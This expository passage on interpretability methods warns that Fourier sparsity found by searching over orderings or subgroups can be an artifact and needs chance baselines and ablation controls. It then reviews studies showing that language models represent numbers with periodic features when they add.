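Every list of numbers is sparse in some basis, for instance one that includes the list itself. Reordering the numbers can also produce a peak in their Fourier spectrum. If we arrange 112 random numbers so that they rise once and fall once around the circle, about 90% of their power is at frequency 1. A sparse spectrum found after trying many orders may therefore be a result of the search rather than of what the network learned.

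The discrete logarithm leaves little room for such a search. It follows from the task, and all 48 generators at p = 113 give the same peaks, with only the frequency numbers changed. The same ordering also makes 496 of the 512 neurons sparse, which an ordering chosen to fit one neuron would not do.

The results of a search over many candidates should be compared with chance. Stander and colleagues must have left the one-element subgroup out of their search, because some neurons scored 1 or more. With that subgroup included, every list would score 0, since each coset holds a single value. For any other proper subgroup of S5, random weights would score about 2 or more, so trying many subgroups can't explain scores below 10⁻⁶. Where the chance level is harder to calculate, one can run the same search on untrained weights or on shuffled copies of the trained ones.

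Two safeguards remain. One is to choose the transform using one set of networks and test it unchanged on others, which Nguyen did by varying the prime and the random initialization. The other, which Nguyen did not do, is to ablate the supposed key components and measure the loss. Ablations also need a control, as Wu and colleagues showed for the coset explanation.

### Language models

Language models also represent numbers with waves, although ordinary addition does not wrap around. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260. The Fourier transforms of its number embeddings and logits peaked at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which suit decimal digits, while slower waves gave the rough size of the answer. Removing the slow waves from the outputs of both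 attention and hidden layers cut accuracy from 99.7% to 5.9%, and removing the fast ones cut it to 27.1%. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the internal vectors of three larger models with a straight line plus circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they inserted the fitted vector for the right number into a GPT-J run with a wrong number, the right answer's logit rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the original vector and 3.1 for a polynomial fit. A fit to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. But on three of five other tasks, including integer division, the fit did worse than a general-purpose one of the same size, so these waves are not the whole representation.

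Spectra, filters and fits to a formula therefore carry over to language models, but the full circuit analysis does not. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, mainly because waves in a + b appear before the answer, but a Pizza network would produce such waves too. The origin of the waves is also less clear than it first seemed. Zhou and colleagues found none in a GPT-2-XL trained on addition from scratch, but *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that they can arise without pre-training, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If an answer spans several tokens, the model must add modulo 1,000, which produces circles, but if it fits in one token, the result depends on the optimiser. A task's natural cycle does not always indicate the right transform either. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), probes trained on a Llama model's ordinary addition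 fitted waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and similar patterns appeared when the model worked with hours (a natural cycle of 12 or 24), months (12) and weekdays (7).
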